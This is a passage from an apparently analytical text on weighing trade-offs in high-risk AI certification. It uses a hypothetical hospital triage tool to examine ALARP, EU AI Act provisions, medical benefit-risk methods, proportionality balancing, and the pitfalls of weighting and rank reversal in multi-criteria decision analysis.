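British law requires employers to reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, an employer must compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives two extreme examples. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

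Most decisions need no calculation, because inspectors compare the employer's precautions with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no good practice to compare with, and the employer then has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice directly. HSE admits that the two usually come in different units, "a bit like comparing apples and pears". In hard cases it uses cost-benefit analysis, which converts both into money. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, gives the rule as a formula. An employer may leave out a measure if

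costs / benefits > DF

where DF is the "disproportion factor". In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the factor would be 1. HSE has no fixed method for setting it, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a public inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

Suppose a hospital using B sees 50,000 emergency patients a year, so the tool misses 150 urgent ones. The hospital could keep a nurse on duty day and night to recheck patients whom the tool narrowly sorted as not urgent. This would cost £500,000 a year and catch 10 of the 150. If one missed patient in 100 dies because of the delay, the nurse would prevent one death every ten years on average. At £2 million per death prevented, and ignoring lesser injuries, the benefit would be £200,000 a year, so the cost would be 2.5 times the benefit.

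| Disproportion factor | Most the hospital must spend per year | Must it employ the nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | £200,000 | No |
| 2 (low risk to the public) | £400,000 | No |
| 3 (upper figure for workers) | £600,000 | Yes |
| 10 (high risk to the public) | £2,000,000 | Yes |

The answer depends on whether the risk to patients counts as low or high, and on guesses such as the share of missed patients who die. If only one in 200 dies, the ratio rises to 5, and the nurse is still required only under the factor of 10. HSE expects employers to vary their assumptions in this way, especially when they use cost-benefit analysis to avoid a precaution, and it does not accept that analysis as the only argument.

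Even the arithmetic involves value judgments. HSE discounts future costs by 3.5% a year but future health benefits by only 1.5%, reasoning that people value health more as they get richer. A pound of cost ten years from now therefore counts as 71p today, and a pound of health benefit as 86p.

A large factor reduces the need for precision. If the hospital could say only that preventing a death is worth between £1 million and £4 million, the ratio would lie between 1.25 and 5. A factor of 10 would require the nurse across that range. ALARP can therefore work with a rough common scale, and in extreme cases without one.

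This works because the rule favours safety over the employer's money, time and trouble. But in the choice between A and B, the sacrifice is some other protection that people are owed. A hospital with B could reduce the risk of missed emergencies by switching to A, and under ALARP it must switch unless the losses in fairness, privacy and transparency are grossly disproportionate. A hospital with A could reduce the risks to fairness, privacy and transparency by switching to B, and must do so unless missing ten more patients per 10,000 is grossly disproportionate. If neither sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, the hospital must switch from B to A and then back again. An assessor could prevent this by applying the presumption only to safety, but that would be a mild form of "safety first" and would need its own justification.

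### "As far as possible" and "as far as technically feasible"

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was stricter than ALARP. It required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, with no mention of cost. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this was unworkable because a provider can always add one more precaution.

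The draft AI Act required risks to be reduced "as far as possible" but did not define the phrase. EU medical device law uses the same phrase and defines it as reducing risks without harming the benefit-risk ratio. The Commission had already read the phrase narrowly in 2010, when it objected to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, for treating it much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The European version of the standard then ruled out economic considerations. An association of notified bodies reported that this left people unsure when to stop reducing a risk, and that some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document.

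In practice, manufacturers showed they had done everything possible by showing they had followed the "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino think the term means little more than current good practice in the industry, which can change for bad reasons. In January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. If smaller companies follow the largest ones, such a commercial decision could change what counts as acceptable for everyone.

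Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness like the one in negligence law. Courts consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many deaths but remove most of the benefit of cars. Judges rarely attach numbers to these factors. They look for an obvious disproportion, which they can find by comparing the factors without an exact scale.

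The main objection is that a provider can judge what is "reasonable" in its own favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino respond that the law could adopt ALARP, which gives more weight to reducing risk than to saving money, and that regulators and affected groups could help decide which risks are acceptable. This would limit the provider's bias, but regulators and patients would still have to compare privacy with missed emergencies.

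The final Act is a compromise. In the European Commission's consolidated text, "as far as technically feasible" comes from the European Parliament, and the limit in Article 9(3) to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate comes from the Council. Parliament also wanted residual risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and protective measures to be weighed against the system's benefits. The final text omits the word "reasonably" from the first proposal and leaves out the second entirely.

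In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets the rules for high-risk systems as a version of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which providers must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. This is sensible policy, but Article 9 contains no such test. The court in *Edwards* described "reasonably practicable" as narrower than "physically possible", and Article 9's phrase "technically feasible" seems closer to the latter. The word "reasonably" in Article 9(3) gives Teichmann's interpretation some support. But a provider that rejects a feasible precaution because of its price is relying on an interpretation that courts have not yet tested.

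The feasibility test also doesn't resolve conflicts between requirements. Of the four versions of the triage tool, A does best on safety, B on fairness and transparency, and C on privacy. The assessor can apply "as far as technically feasible" without a common scale only when considering each risk separately. When reducing one risk increases another, the assessor has to return to the "appropriate balance" in Article 9(4).

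### Benefits and risks in medicine

Medical regulators accept even grave risks if the benefits are large enough. ISO 14971 requires a device manufacturer to evaluate each residual risk and then the overall residual risk in relation to the benefits of the intended use. The manufacturer must choose its method and criteria in advance. Evaluating the risks together can reveal problems that are missed when each is evaluated separately. For example, a warning never to leave an unconscious patient alone on an X-ray table and a warning to stand well back during the exposure are each sensible, but staff can't follow both.

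The standard requires an overall comparison but supplies no common scale, since it prescribes neither a formula for combining risks nor an acceptable level of risk. Comparing risks with benefits can show that a precaution would do more harm than good. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite guidance on electrosurgical units, which use electric current to cut tissue. Reducing the power below the effective level would lower one risk but make the device useless. The comparison can also count against a device whose maker has done everything feasible, if the remaining risk is too high for the benefit.

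Medicines regulators make this comparison in a more structured way. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fill in a table covering the patient's condition, the current treatments, the benefits of the new drug, and its risks and how to manage them. For each, they record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses an "effects table", which lists a drug's main good and bad effects with their size and the uncertainty about them. Neither table has weights or a total score, and the reviewers explain their overall judgment in words.

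In a project that began in 2009, the EMA tested a more formal approach, multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), with assessors at five national agencies. They scored the effects of medicines and gave each effect a weight. Full models proved most useful in difficult cases, where the verdict depended on how much each effect mattered. For routine work, the EMA adopted the effects table.

Regulators have also tried basing the weights on patients' preferences. In an EMA pilot on advanced cancer, 139 people, most of them regulators, answered questions about how they would trade survival against side effects. The questionnaire was easy to use and showed how preferences varied from person to person. That variation makes a single average weight hard to justify, because the same drug may be a good choice for one patient and a bad one for another.

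The FDA's device centre sponsored a survey of how much risk people with obesity would accept for a given weight loss. In 2015 it approved an implant that had missed the main target of its clinical trial, partly because the survey suggested that some patients would accept the risks for the weight loss the implant achieved. Patients who disagreed could refuse the implant, so the survey didn't need to show that every patient would make this choice.

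The FDA kept narrative judgment because it worried that a quantitative model would hide the subjective judgments behind it. This is a fair concern, since readers can easily mistake a total score for a measurement. But narrative can hide the same judgments. If a reviewer writes only that "the benefits outweigh the risks", nobody can tell how much more risk would have changed the conclusion. The EMA seems right to conclude that a table and written reasons are enough when the answer is clear, and that in close cases a model can show which judgments the answer depends on.

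Patient preferences are harder to use in judging the triage tool. A patient who takes a drug usually receives both its benefits and its side effects, so that patient's preferences carry authority. With the triage tool, the people whose records trained the model lose privacy, while future emergency patients receive most of the benefit. A survey of emergency patients would show how much of other people's privacy they were willing to give up. Emergency patients also can't easily refuse the tool and choose another.

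### Comparing the tool with present practice

The FDA's table includes current treatments because a drug's risks are harder to justify if patients already have a good alternative. For the triage tool, the alternative is N, in which nurses sort patients without it.

| | B compared with N | A compared with N |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed urgent cases per 10,000** | 10 fewer | 20 fewer |
| **Fairness gap** | 2 points narrower | 1 point narrower |
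| **Attacker's advantage** | 4 points higher | 6 points higher |
| **Decisions a reviewer can reconstruct** | 5 percentage points more | 30 percentage points fewer |

B is better than N on safety, fairness and transparency, and worse only on privacy. An assessor who prefers N would have to believe that the attacker's 4-point advantage outweighs all three improvements. Among a hospital's 50,000 emergency patients a year, B would miss 50 fewer urgent cases than N. If the training data came from ordinary emergency visits, it is hard to see how the privacy loss could outweigh that. If it came from an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal a diagnosis, and the case for B would be weaker. The assessor can reach both conclusions without an exact exchange rate between privacy and the other requirements.

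A is better than N on two requirements and worse on two. Calling this a draw would treat a one-point change in the fairness gap as equal to 20 missed patients. The count would also change if the assessor split safety into missed strokes and missed heart attacks. The assessor has to decide whether avoiding 20 missed cases and slightly narrowing the fairness gap justifies the loss of privacy and the loss of clear reasons for another 30% of decisions. Losing those reasons could also affect safety later, because reviewers will find it harder to learn why A missed a patient. Many assessors would still accept A because it misses only half as many patients as the nurses do.

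If A performs badly, the hospital can end the extra risk to patients by switching it off and returning to N, but it can't undo the loss of privacy once an attacker has learned whose records were in the training data. An assessor who is unsure about the privacy figure therefore has a reason to ask for a better test before approval, while some uncertainties about safety can wait for a closely monitored trial.

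Comparing A and B with present practice can show that both are improvements, but not which is better. The comparison can also be too lenient, since almost any tool would look acceptable in a hospital with very poor triage.

### Proportionality and the weighing of rights

Courts face a similar problem when a public authority limits a right in order to protect something else. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows such limits only if they respect the essence of the right and are proportionate. Courts commonly divide proportionality into three tests:

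1. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve a legitimate aim.
2. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim equally well.
3. It must be balanced, meaning that the gain justifies the loss to the people whose right it limits.

The first two tests need no common scale because, as with dominance, the assessor compares safety only with safety and privacy only with privacy. If the aim is to miss fewer emergencies, all four versions of the triage tool are suitable, because each misses fewer than the 40 that nurses miss. D is unnecessary because C misses the same number of patients and intrudes less on privacy. A is necessary because no other version is as safe. B is also necessary, though only just, because C is more private but misses two more patients per 10,000.

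The third test requires a comparison between them. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a "weight formula" to show how courts make it:

W₁,₂ = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously a measure interferes with the first principle, such as privacy. I₂ is how seriously the second principle, such as protecting health, would suffer without the measure. W₁ and W₂ are the principles' abstract weights, meaning their importance apart from the case, and R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the evidence on each side. Alexy grades interference as light, moderate or serious, with the values 1, 2 and 4. Reliability can be 1, ½ or ¼. The first principle prevails if the result is above 1, and the second prevails if it is below 1. A result of 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the choice to the legislature. For example, Alexy rates the duty to print health warnings on tobacco as a light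 interference with producers' freedom, and the danger of smoking as serious. If everything else is equal, the result is ¼, so health prevails.

The formula makes a court's reasoning easier to follow, but its result depends heavily on the numbers assigned to the words. Suppose an assessor considers B's interference with privacy moderate and has reliable evidence of it. Keeping N would be a serious loss for health, but the evidence is only plausible, because nobody knows how many of the missed patients would come to harm. With equal abstract weights, the result is (2 × 1)/(4 × ½) = 1, a stalemate. If the assessor's views stayed the same but the three grades were worth 1, 2 and 3, the result would be 1.33 and privacy would prevail. If the grades were worth 1, 3 and 9, it would be 0.67 and health would prevail.

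The formula therefore requires a common scale that specifies how many times worse a serious interference is than a moderate one. Using the grades without numbers would require less, but the assessor would still need to know that a "serious" loss of privacy is comparable to a "serious" loss of health.

Critics deny that judges can make such comparisons. In a case on interstate commerce, the American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Jürgen Habermas objected that there are no rational standards for weighing rights, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. He also thought rights lose their special force if a large enough public benefit can outweigh them.

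Alexy replied that people can make rational judgments about how serious an interference is, as the tobacco example shows. He added that judges compare privacy with health indirectly, by asking how much each loss matters from the standpoint of the constitution. This resembles Chang's point that a comparison needs a covering consideration. The Brazilian legal scholar Virgílio Afonso da Silva likewise argued that the lack of a common measure doesn't make two principles incomparable in a particular case.

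These replies refute the claim that all weighing of rights is arbitrary, since a trivial interference with one right can clearly matter less than a grave threat to another. They are less convincing when both losses are moderate, because the constitution may not settle which matters more. The Charter's protection of a right's essence partly answers Habermas's second objection. It acts as a minimum that no benefit elsewhere can justify going below, although courts still have to decide where the essence of privacy begins.

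### Sensitive data and bias tests: a conflict settled by law

Sometimes the legislature settles a conflict between rights in advance. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act, for example, addressed the use of sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, in bias tests. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses that paragraph as part of a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The European Union deleted the paragraph in July 2026 and moved its rules to Article 4a.

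Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must also meet six conditions, in addition to ordinary data protection law:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
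- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data was not enough.

The new article also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process the data only if the bias could harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and they have no duty to test for bias. The legislature extended the permission because bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*,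 members added safeguards so that the data would be processed only where strictly necessary.

This rule sets conditions for the fairness test instead of specifying how much privacy may be given up for a given gain in fairness. The first condition resembles the necessity test, because the provider must use less sensitive data if that would be enough. The other conditions limit the harm and leave a record. The law permits the fairness test if the provider meets all the conditions and forbids it otherwise, however much the test might reveal. In Alexy's general account, when one principle takes precedence over another under certain conditions, those conditions become a rule. The legislature did the balancing once so that each provider would not have to repeat it.

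So the triage tool's supplier may use patients' ethnicity to measure the 4-point gap in A if anonymised data would not be enough, but it must not keep the data to train a later product. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could also stop the supplier from giving the records to an outside laboratory to repeat the test. The fixed rule is easier to apply than case-by-case balancing, but it may prevent a check that would make the bias test more trustworthy.

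The rule settles only whether the supplier may run the test. If the test shows that narrowing the gap would make the model less private, Article 4a doesn't determine how much privacy to give up.

### Shortfalls that a trade-off makes unavoidable

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an AI Assessment Catalog from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute IAIS, addresses systems that can't do well on everything. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first rates the need for protection in each dimension as low, medium or high, based on the harm the system could cause. A system that decides on medical treatment, for example, has a high need for protection on fairness.

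The assessor then grades the residual risks in every dimension with a medium or high need for protection as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The final verdict depends on these grades:

- If the risks in any of these dimensions are unacceptable, the system fails.
- If the risks in all of them are negligible, it passes.
- If some are non-negligible but none is unacceptable, it can pass only if the remaining risks are plausibly unavoidable because of conflicting objectives, and someone has justified the chosen priorities.

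The third outcome allows a limited shortfall. Under the minimum levels from the previous section, C fails because its fairness gap is 6 points and the limit is 5. Under the catalogue, missing a criterion does not automatically mean failure. If the assessor judged the 6-point gap non-negligible but acceptable, the supplier could argue that it was an unavoidable result of C's strong privacy protection. The supplier would need evidence, such as records of retuning the private training and trying other clipping rules. C would still fail if the gap came from careless tuning.

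This is stricter than ALARP in one respect, because the catalogue's final test does not list expense as a justification for a remaining risk. Under ALARP, an employer can refuse a precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, but the supplier of C has to show that reducing the risk further would conflict with another objective.

The catalogue avoids a common scale by using three grades and asking whether a shortfall was avoidable. But whether a shortfall is avoidable depends on the level required elsewhere. C's 6-point gap might be unavoidable if an attacker's advantage must stay at 1 point, but avoidable if 4 points would do, as B suggests. The assessor therefore has to ask why C needs to be that private before accepting that the gap is unavoidable. Poretschkin and colleagues recognise this problem, so they require a justification of the priorities as well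 as evidence of a conflict. In credit scoring, for example, they say it may be right to accept less accurate predictions in return for a model that experts can interpret.

The grades also require judgment. If an assessor calls C's gap "unacceptable", the discussion ends, whereas "acceptable" allows the supplier to defend it. The catalogue ties the grade to the need for protection, but gives no figure at which a fairness gap in triage becomes unacceptable. It also calls for someone at the organisation using the system to have the authority to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

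A and B could both pass under these rules. A's supplier would have to show that making more than 60% of decisions reconstructable would cause the system to miss more patients. B's supplier would have to show that missing fewer patients would mean losing some of the system's clear records, privacy or fairness. Each supplier would also have to defend its priorities, and the assessor might find both defences reasonable.

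## Scoring and weighting the requirements

A and B both reach the minimum levels, and an assessor could reasonably accept the remaining risks of either. To rank them, someone has to compare ten extra missed patients with B's advantages on fairness, privacy and transparency. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which European medicines regulators have tested, usually does this by giving each option a total score. The assessor judges how much each requirement matters, and the method turns those judgments into a common scale. But it can produce a ranking that the judgments don't support, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss.

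### The additive model

The usual formula is a weighted sum. For a configuration *a* and four criteria,

*V*(*a*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*a*) + *w*₃*v*₃(*a*) + *w*₄*v*₄(*a*)

where *v*₁(*a*) is the configuration's score on the first criterion, *w*₁ is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A common way of scoring gives 0 to the worst submitted version on each criterion and 100 to the best, and places the others between them in proportion. Suppose the supplier submits A, B and C, and the assessor gives safety a weight of 0.4 and each of the other requirements 0.2.

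| | Safety (0.4) | Fairness (0.2) | Privacy (0.2) | Transparency (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 | **53.3** |
| **B** | 16.7 | 100 | 40 | 100 | **54.7** |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | **20.0** |

B scores low on safety because it misses 30 patients, near the top of the range of 20 to 32 for the submitted versions, but it still wins by 1.3 points.

Proportional scoring assumes that going from 32 missed patients to 31 is worth as much as going from 21 to 20. An assessor who disagrees can choose the scores for a few intermediate levels directly, and the formula still works.

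The sum also requires mutual preferential independence, which is harder to satisfy. This means that preferences on some criteria must not depend on the levels of the others (Kujawski 2003, *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*). Suppose two versions of the tool have the same privacy figure and the same fairness gap. The first misses 25 patients and 60% of its decisions can be reconstructed, while the second misses 28 and 95% can be reconstructed. Under this condition, an assessor who prefers the first version when both have a gap of 1 point must also prefer it when both have a gap of 15 points. But at 15 points the hospital needs clear records to find out why the tool is failing one group, so the assessor might switch to the second. No set of weights can reproduce both preferences, because a shared gap adds the same amount to both totals.

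If an assessor keeps answering "it depends" when asked to trade one requirement against another, the answer may depend on how well the system meets the other requirements. To check, the analyst can ask each question twice, first with the other requirements at their best levels and then with them at their worst. If the answers differ, the assessor can combine the interacting requirements into one, or use a more complex model that allows for the interaction.

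### What a weight means

In an additive model, giving safety twice the weight of privacy means that cutting missed patients from 32 to 20 is worth twice as much as cutting the attacker's advantage from 6 points to 1. It does not mean that safety is twice as important as privacy in general. If the range of either criterion were different, the same weights would imply a different trade-off between missed patients and the attacker's advantage.

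Swing weighting is a way of asking about these ranges. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, describes the steps, which for the triage tool would be as follows:

1. The assessor imagines a version with the worst submitted figure on everything: 32 missed patients, a gap of 6 points, an advantage of 6 points and 60% reconstructable decisions.
2. The assessor chooses which one of these to improve to its best submitted figure. If the choice is safety, the swing from 32 to 20 gets 100 points.
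3. The assessor rates every other swing against that one. Here each gets 50.
4. Dividing by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

These answers imply exchange rates between the requirements. Twelve missed patients are worth 40 points of the total score, so each is worth 3.3. A point on the fairness gap is worth 6.7, a point of the attacker's advantage 4, and a percentage point of transparency 0.57. B's narrower fairness gap is therefore worth 2 missed patients, its better privacy 2.4 and its clearer records 6, for a total of 10.4. B misses ten more patients than A, so it wins by the equivalent of 0.4 of a missed patient in every 10,000.

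An earlier section supposed that reasonable people could value B's three advantages at anywhere from 5 to 15 missed patients. The weights used here put the value at 10.4. If the assessor had rated the transparency swing at 45 instead of 50, the value would have been 9.8 and A would have scored higher. Few people could say with confidence that a swing deserves 50 points rather than 45, so this total can't settle the choice between A and B. One remedy is to use a range of weights, as the next section explains.

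### The case for explicit weights

People who defend weighting argue that every decision implies trade-offs, so assessors should make them explicit. If an assessor only announces a verdict for A, others can't tell how much the assessor valued B's advantages. But a patients' group that can see the weights can object that clearer records aren't worth six missed emergencies, and the assessor has to answer.

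The main British government manual on the subject, the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), says that analysts should explicitly address whose preferences the scores and weights represent. In AI regulation, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) accepts that weights, measures and rules for combining them will vary with the context and the designer. It asks providers to declare and justify these choices in a standard format, so that oversight bodies can compare trade-offs across providers and over time. Danielson's *MCDA for Complex Public Decisions* argues that such decisions can rarely be reduced to a single objective and that multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) could help with the conflicts of value they involve.

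One advantage of writing weights down is that others can point out when they are wrong. The process of finding weights can also be useful in itself. *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) reports that many researchers value the insights gained while people state their preferences as much as the results calculated afterwards. An assessor who has never considered how many missed patients they would accept in exchange for clear records will have to do so to set the weights.

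But the same review warns that the weights people give can depend heavily on how they are asked, as one would expect if assessors had no exact exchange rate in mind. The argument for explicitness therefore supports publishing the weights but not treating the total as a measurement. The government manual also claims less for multi-criteria analysis than some of its users do. It warns that the method is not a short cut, and it keeps the final choice as a separate stage because no technique can include every judgment the decision needs.

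Some methods calculate weights from the data to avoid relying on the assessor's judgment. *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Wolny, 2025) describes the entropy method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the options vary more. Wolny rates it highest for resisting subjectivity, but notes that it uses only statistical properties and ignores how much each criterion matters to the decision. If the four versions of the triage tool differed widely in the size of their installation files but only slightly in how many strokes they missed, this method could give file size the larger weight. An assessor who used it would still be making a value judgment, because they would be treating the criteria that vary most as the most important, and this would be hard to defend to a patient.

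### How a losing version can change the winner

Suppose the supplier also submits D. A dominates D, so D can't win and shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. But only 20% of D's decisions are reconstructable, which widens the transparency scale from 60–95% to 20–95%. A's 60% now scores 53.3 instead of 0, although A hasn't changed. With the same weights, A leads B by 64.0 to 54.7.

This happens because the range of transparency scores grew from 35 points to 75 while the weight on transparency stayed at 0.2. Each percentage point of transparency used to add 0.57 of a point to the total and now adds 0.27. The supplier has more than halved the effect of each point by submitting a bad version, although no one decided that transparency matters less.

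The assessor can fix this by scaling transparency's weight in proportion to its range. Multiplying 0.2 by 75/35 gives 0.43, and dividing all four weights by their new sum makes them total 1 again. Safety then has a weight of 0.33, fairness and privacy 0.16 each, and transparency 0.35. B leads again, by 63.1 to 62.0. Transparency's weight is now slightly higher than safety's because the assessor's original answers imply that going from 20% to 95% reconstructable decisions is worth slightly more than missing 12 fewer patients. This does not mean that transparency is more important than safety in general.

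Removing versions can have the same effect as adding them. C falls below the minimum fairness level, so an assessor might remove both C and D before scoring. With only two versions left, on each criterion one scores 0 and the other 100.

| Versions scored, with weights fixed at 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 | A | B | Implied value of B's three advantages, in missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40.0 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
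| A, B and C | 53.3 | 54.7 | 10.4 |
| A, B, C and D | 64.0 | 54.7 | 7.2 |

The implied value of B's advantages falls by half from the first row to the last. A supplier that prefers to sell A, perhaps because it is cheaper to run, could obtain the last row by submitting D. Removing dominated versions first would stop that trick but not others. Suppose a version matched C except that it missed 31 patients and let a reviewer reconstruct 20% of its decisions. It would not be dominated, and adding it to A, B and C would put A ahead by the same 64.0 to 54.7.

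*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (Steele et al., 2008) shows that changing the scoring scales can change the ranking from a weighted average, even when the weights stay the same. An analyst therefore can't ask for the weights first, as a statement of values, and choose the scales later as a technical detail.

People who understand this should adjust their weights when a range changes, but in practice they adjust too little. Monat collects studies that measured the adjustment on an index where 0 means no change and 1 means the full correction. The results ranged from 0.07 to 0.78, and the average was 0.34 in the two studies that reported one. In another set of experiments, five of the six found no adjustment.

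Monat's example is a choice between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer cares most about price and gives it a weight of 0.7. On a scale fitted to these three cars, the cheapest scores the maximum for price and the most expensive scores zero. The cheapest wins easily, although it is the worst on fuel economy and style, worst or tied for worst on performance, and only $200 cheaper than a much better car. It still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer makes 62% of the correction, which is more than most people make.

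Monat's solution is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, at levels the decision-maker considers terrible and excellent, and to ask for plain importance weights. Among 42 students and staff who compared three similar cars, 14% ranked the worst car above the second-best with swing weights and fitted scales, and none did with fixed scales. However, Monat designed the experiment around the kind of case in which fitted scales do badly, and 41 people still picked the best car with swing weights, compared with all 42 with fixed scales.

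Fixed scales solve the problem of D, because submitting another version no longer moves the ends, but they don't remove the link between weights and ranges. Suppose each scale for the triage tool runs from the minimum acceptable level to a perfect score: 35 to 0 missed patients, a gap of 5 to 0 points, an advantage of 6 to 0 points, and 50% to 100% reconstructable decisions. With weights of 0.4 and 0.2, B beats A by 38.4 to 25.1. If the scales instead start from 40 missed patients, a gap of 25 points, an advantage of 50 points and 0% reconstructable decisions, A beats B by 66.4 to 65.0. Both sets of scales are defensible, but treating safety as twice as important as each of the other requirements favours B on the first set and A on the second.

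An assessor should fix the scales before seeing the submissions and then ask swing questions about those fixed ranges. Monat doubts that fixed scales should be combined with swing weights, since this seems to account for the range twice. But the scale only determines what 100 points stand for, and the assessor still has to judge how much they are worth.

An assessor can detect the fault in someone else's analysis by looking for a score that changed even though the product did not. The most direct check is to remove each losing version in turn and recalculate the scores. If the order of the remaining versions changes, the assessor should convert the weights into exchange rates, such as percentage points of transparency per missed patient, and ask which set of rates anyone believes.

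### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, is one of the best-known MCDA methods. Instead of scoring options on a measured scale, the assessor compares them in pairs, saying for example that A is three times as good as B on safety. The assessor compares the criteria in pairs as well. The answers form a matrix *C*, and the method calculates the weights *w* by solving

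*Cw* = λ*w*

where λ is the largest number for which a solution exists. If the answers are perfectly consistent, this simply returns the stated ratios. In the original version, the scores on each criterion are shares that add up to 1.

Suppose an assessor compares systems A and B only on safety and transparency, and weights the two requirements equally. A is three times as good as B on safety, and B is four times as good as A on transparency. If the scores for each requirement sum to 1, A gets 0.75 for safety and 0.20 for transparency, an average of 0.475. B gets 0.25 and 0.80, an average of 0.525, so B ranks higher.

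The supplier then submits a copy of B with a different colour scheme. The safety shares are now in the ratio 3:1:1, and the transparency shares 1:4:4. A's average is 0.356 and B's is 0.322, so A beats both B and its copy. The copy takes a much larger share of transparency, where B is strong, than of safety, where B is weak. As with D, the transparency scale changed but its weight did not.

Belton and Gear (1983) were the first to study this problem, called rank reversal, in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. Their repair changes the criterion weights whenever a new option is added, so that the existing options keep their relative standing (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*). In the example, this raises the weight of transparency from 0.50 to 0.59, and B leads A again. *Explaining and Rectifying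 AHP Reversals* also avoids reversals by linking the weights to how the scores are normalised.

Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas replied that reversals are not always a fault, because a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. They also offered an "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025, *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*). In the triage example, the ideal mode gives A 0.625 and B 0.667 with or without the copy. It doesn't prevent reversals when the new option is the best on some criterion. A third version with records twice as clear as B's would halve B's transparency score and put A ahead of B by 0.56 to 0.42.

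The reply about context has some merit, since a person who buys a painting partly because it is unique has a reason to want it less when a copy turns up. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that reversal doesn't invalidate the method, but that users must identify the situations it suits. Certification is rarely one of these, because a copy of B doesn't affect how many patients B misses or how easily a reviewer can follow its decisions. If a new version does give the assessor relevant information, such as that a gap of 1 point is technically feasible, the assessor should raise the required level openly and say why, instead of letting the arithmetic change the order of A and B.

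Kujawski gives the example of the 2002 Winter Olympics, where Michelle Kwan was ahead of Sarah Hughes with one leading skater, Irina Slutskaya, still to perform. The rules added half of a skater's placing in the short programme to her placing in the long one, and the lowest total won. Kwan had 2.5 points and Hughes had 3.0. Slutskaya then came second in the long programme, which pushed Kwan down to third and raised Kwan's total to 3.5. Hughes was now ahead of Kwan, although neither had skated again, and she won the gold medal on a tie-break with Slutskaya. In Kujawski's AHP model of the contest, which uses one imaginary judge, adding Slutskaya also moves Hughes ahead of Kwan in the original mode but not in the ideal mode.

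Mazurek and Calvo found that the AHP can also reverse a ranking when the options stay the same. Astronauts had compared pairs of capabilities for a planned space station in lunar orbit, marking which mattered more. In NASA's manual, each preference counted as 2 and each tie as 1. When six of the capabilities were ranked this way, rubbish removal came just above a table in the living quarters. Counting each preference as 6 instead put the table ahead, although the astronauts' answers hadn't changed. Those answers had passed the usual consistency test. Mazurek and Calvo prove that this kind of reversal can't happen if the weights come from geometric means instead of Saaty's equation.

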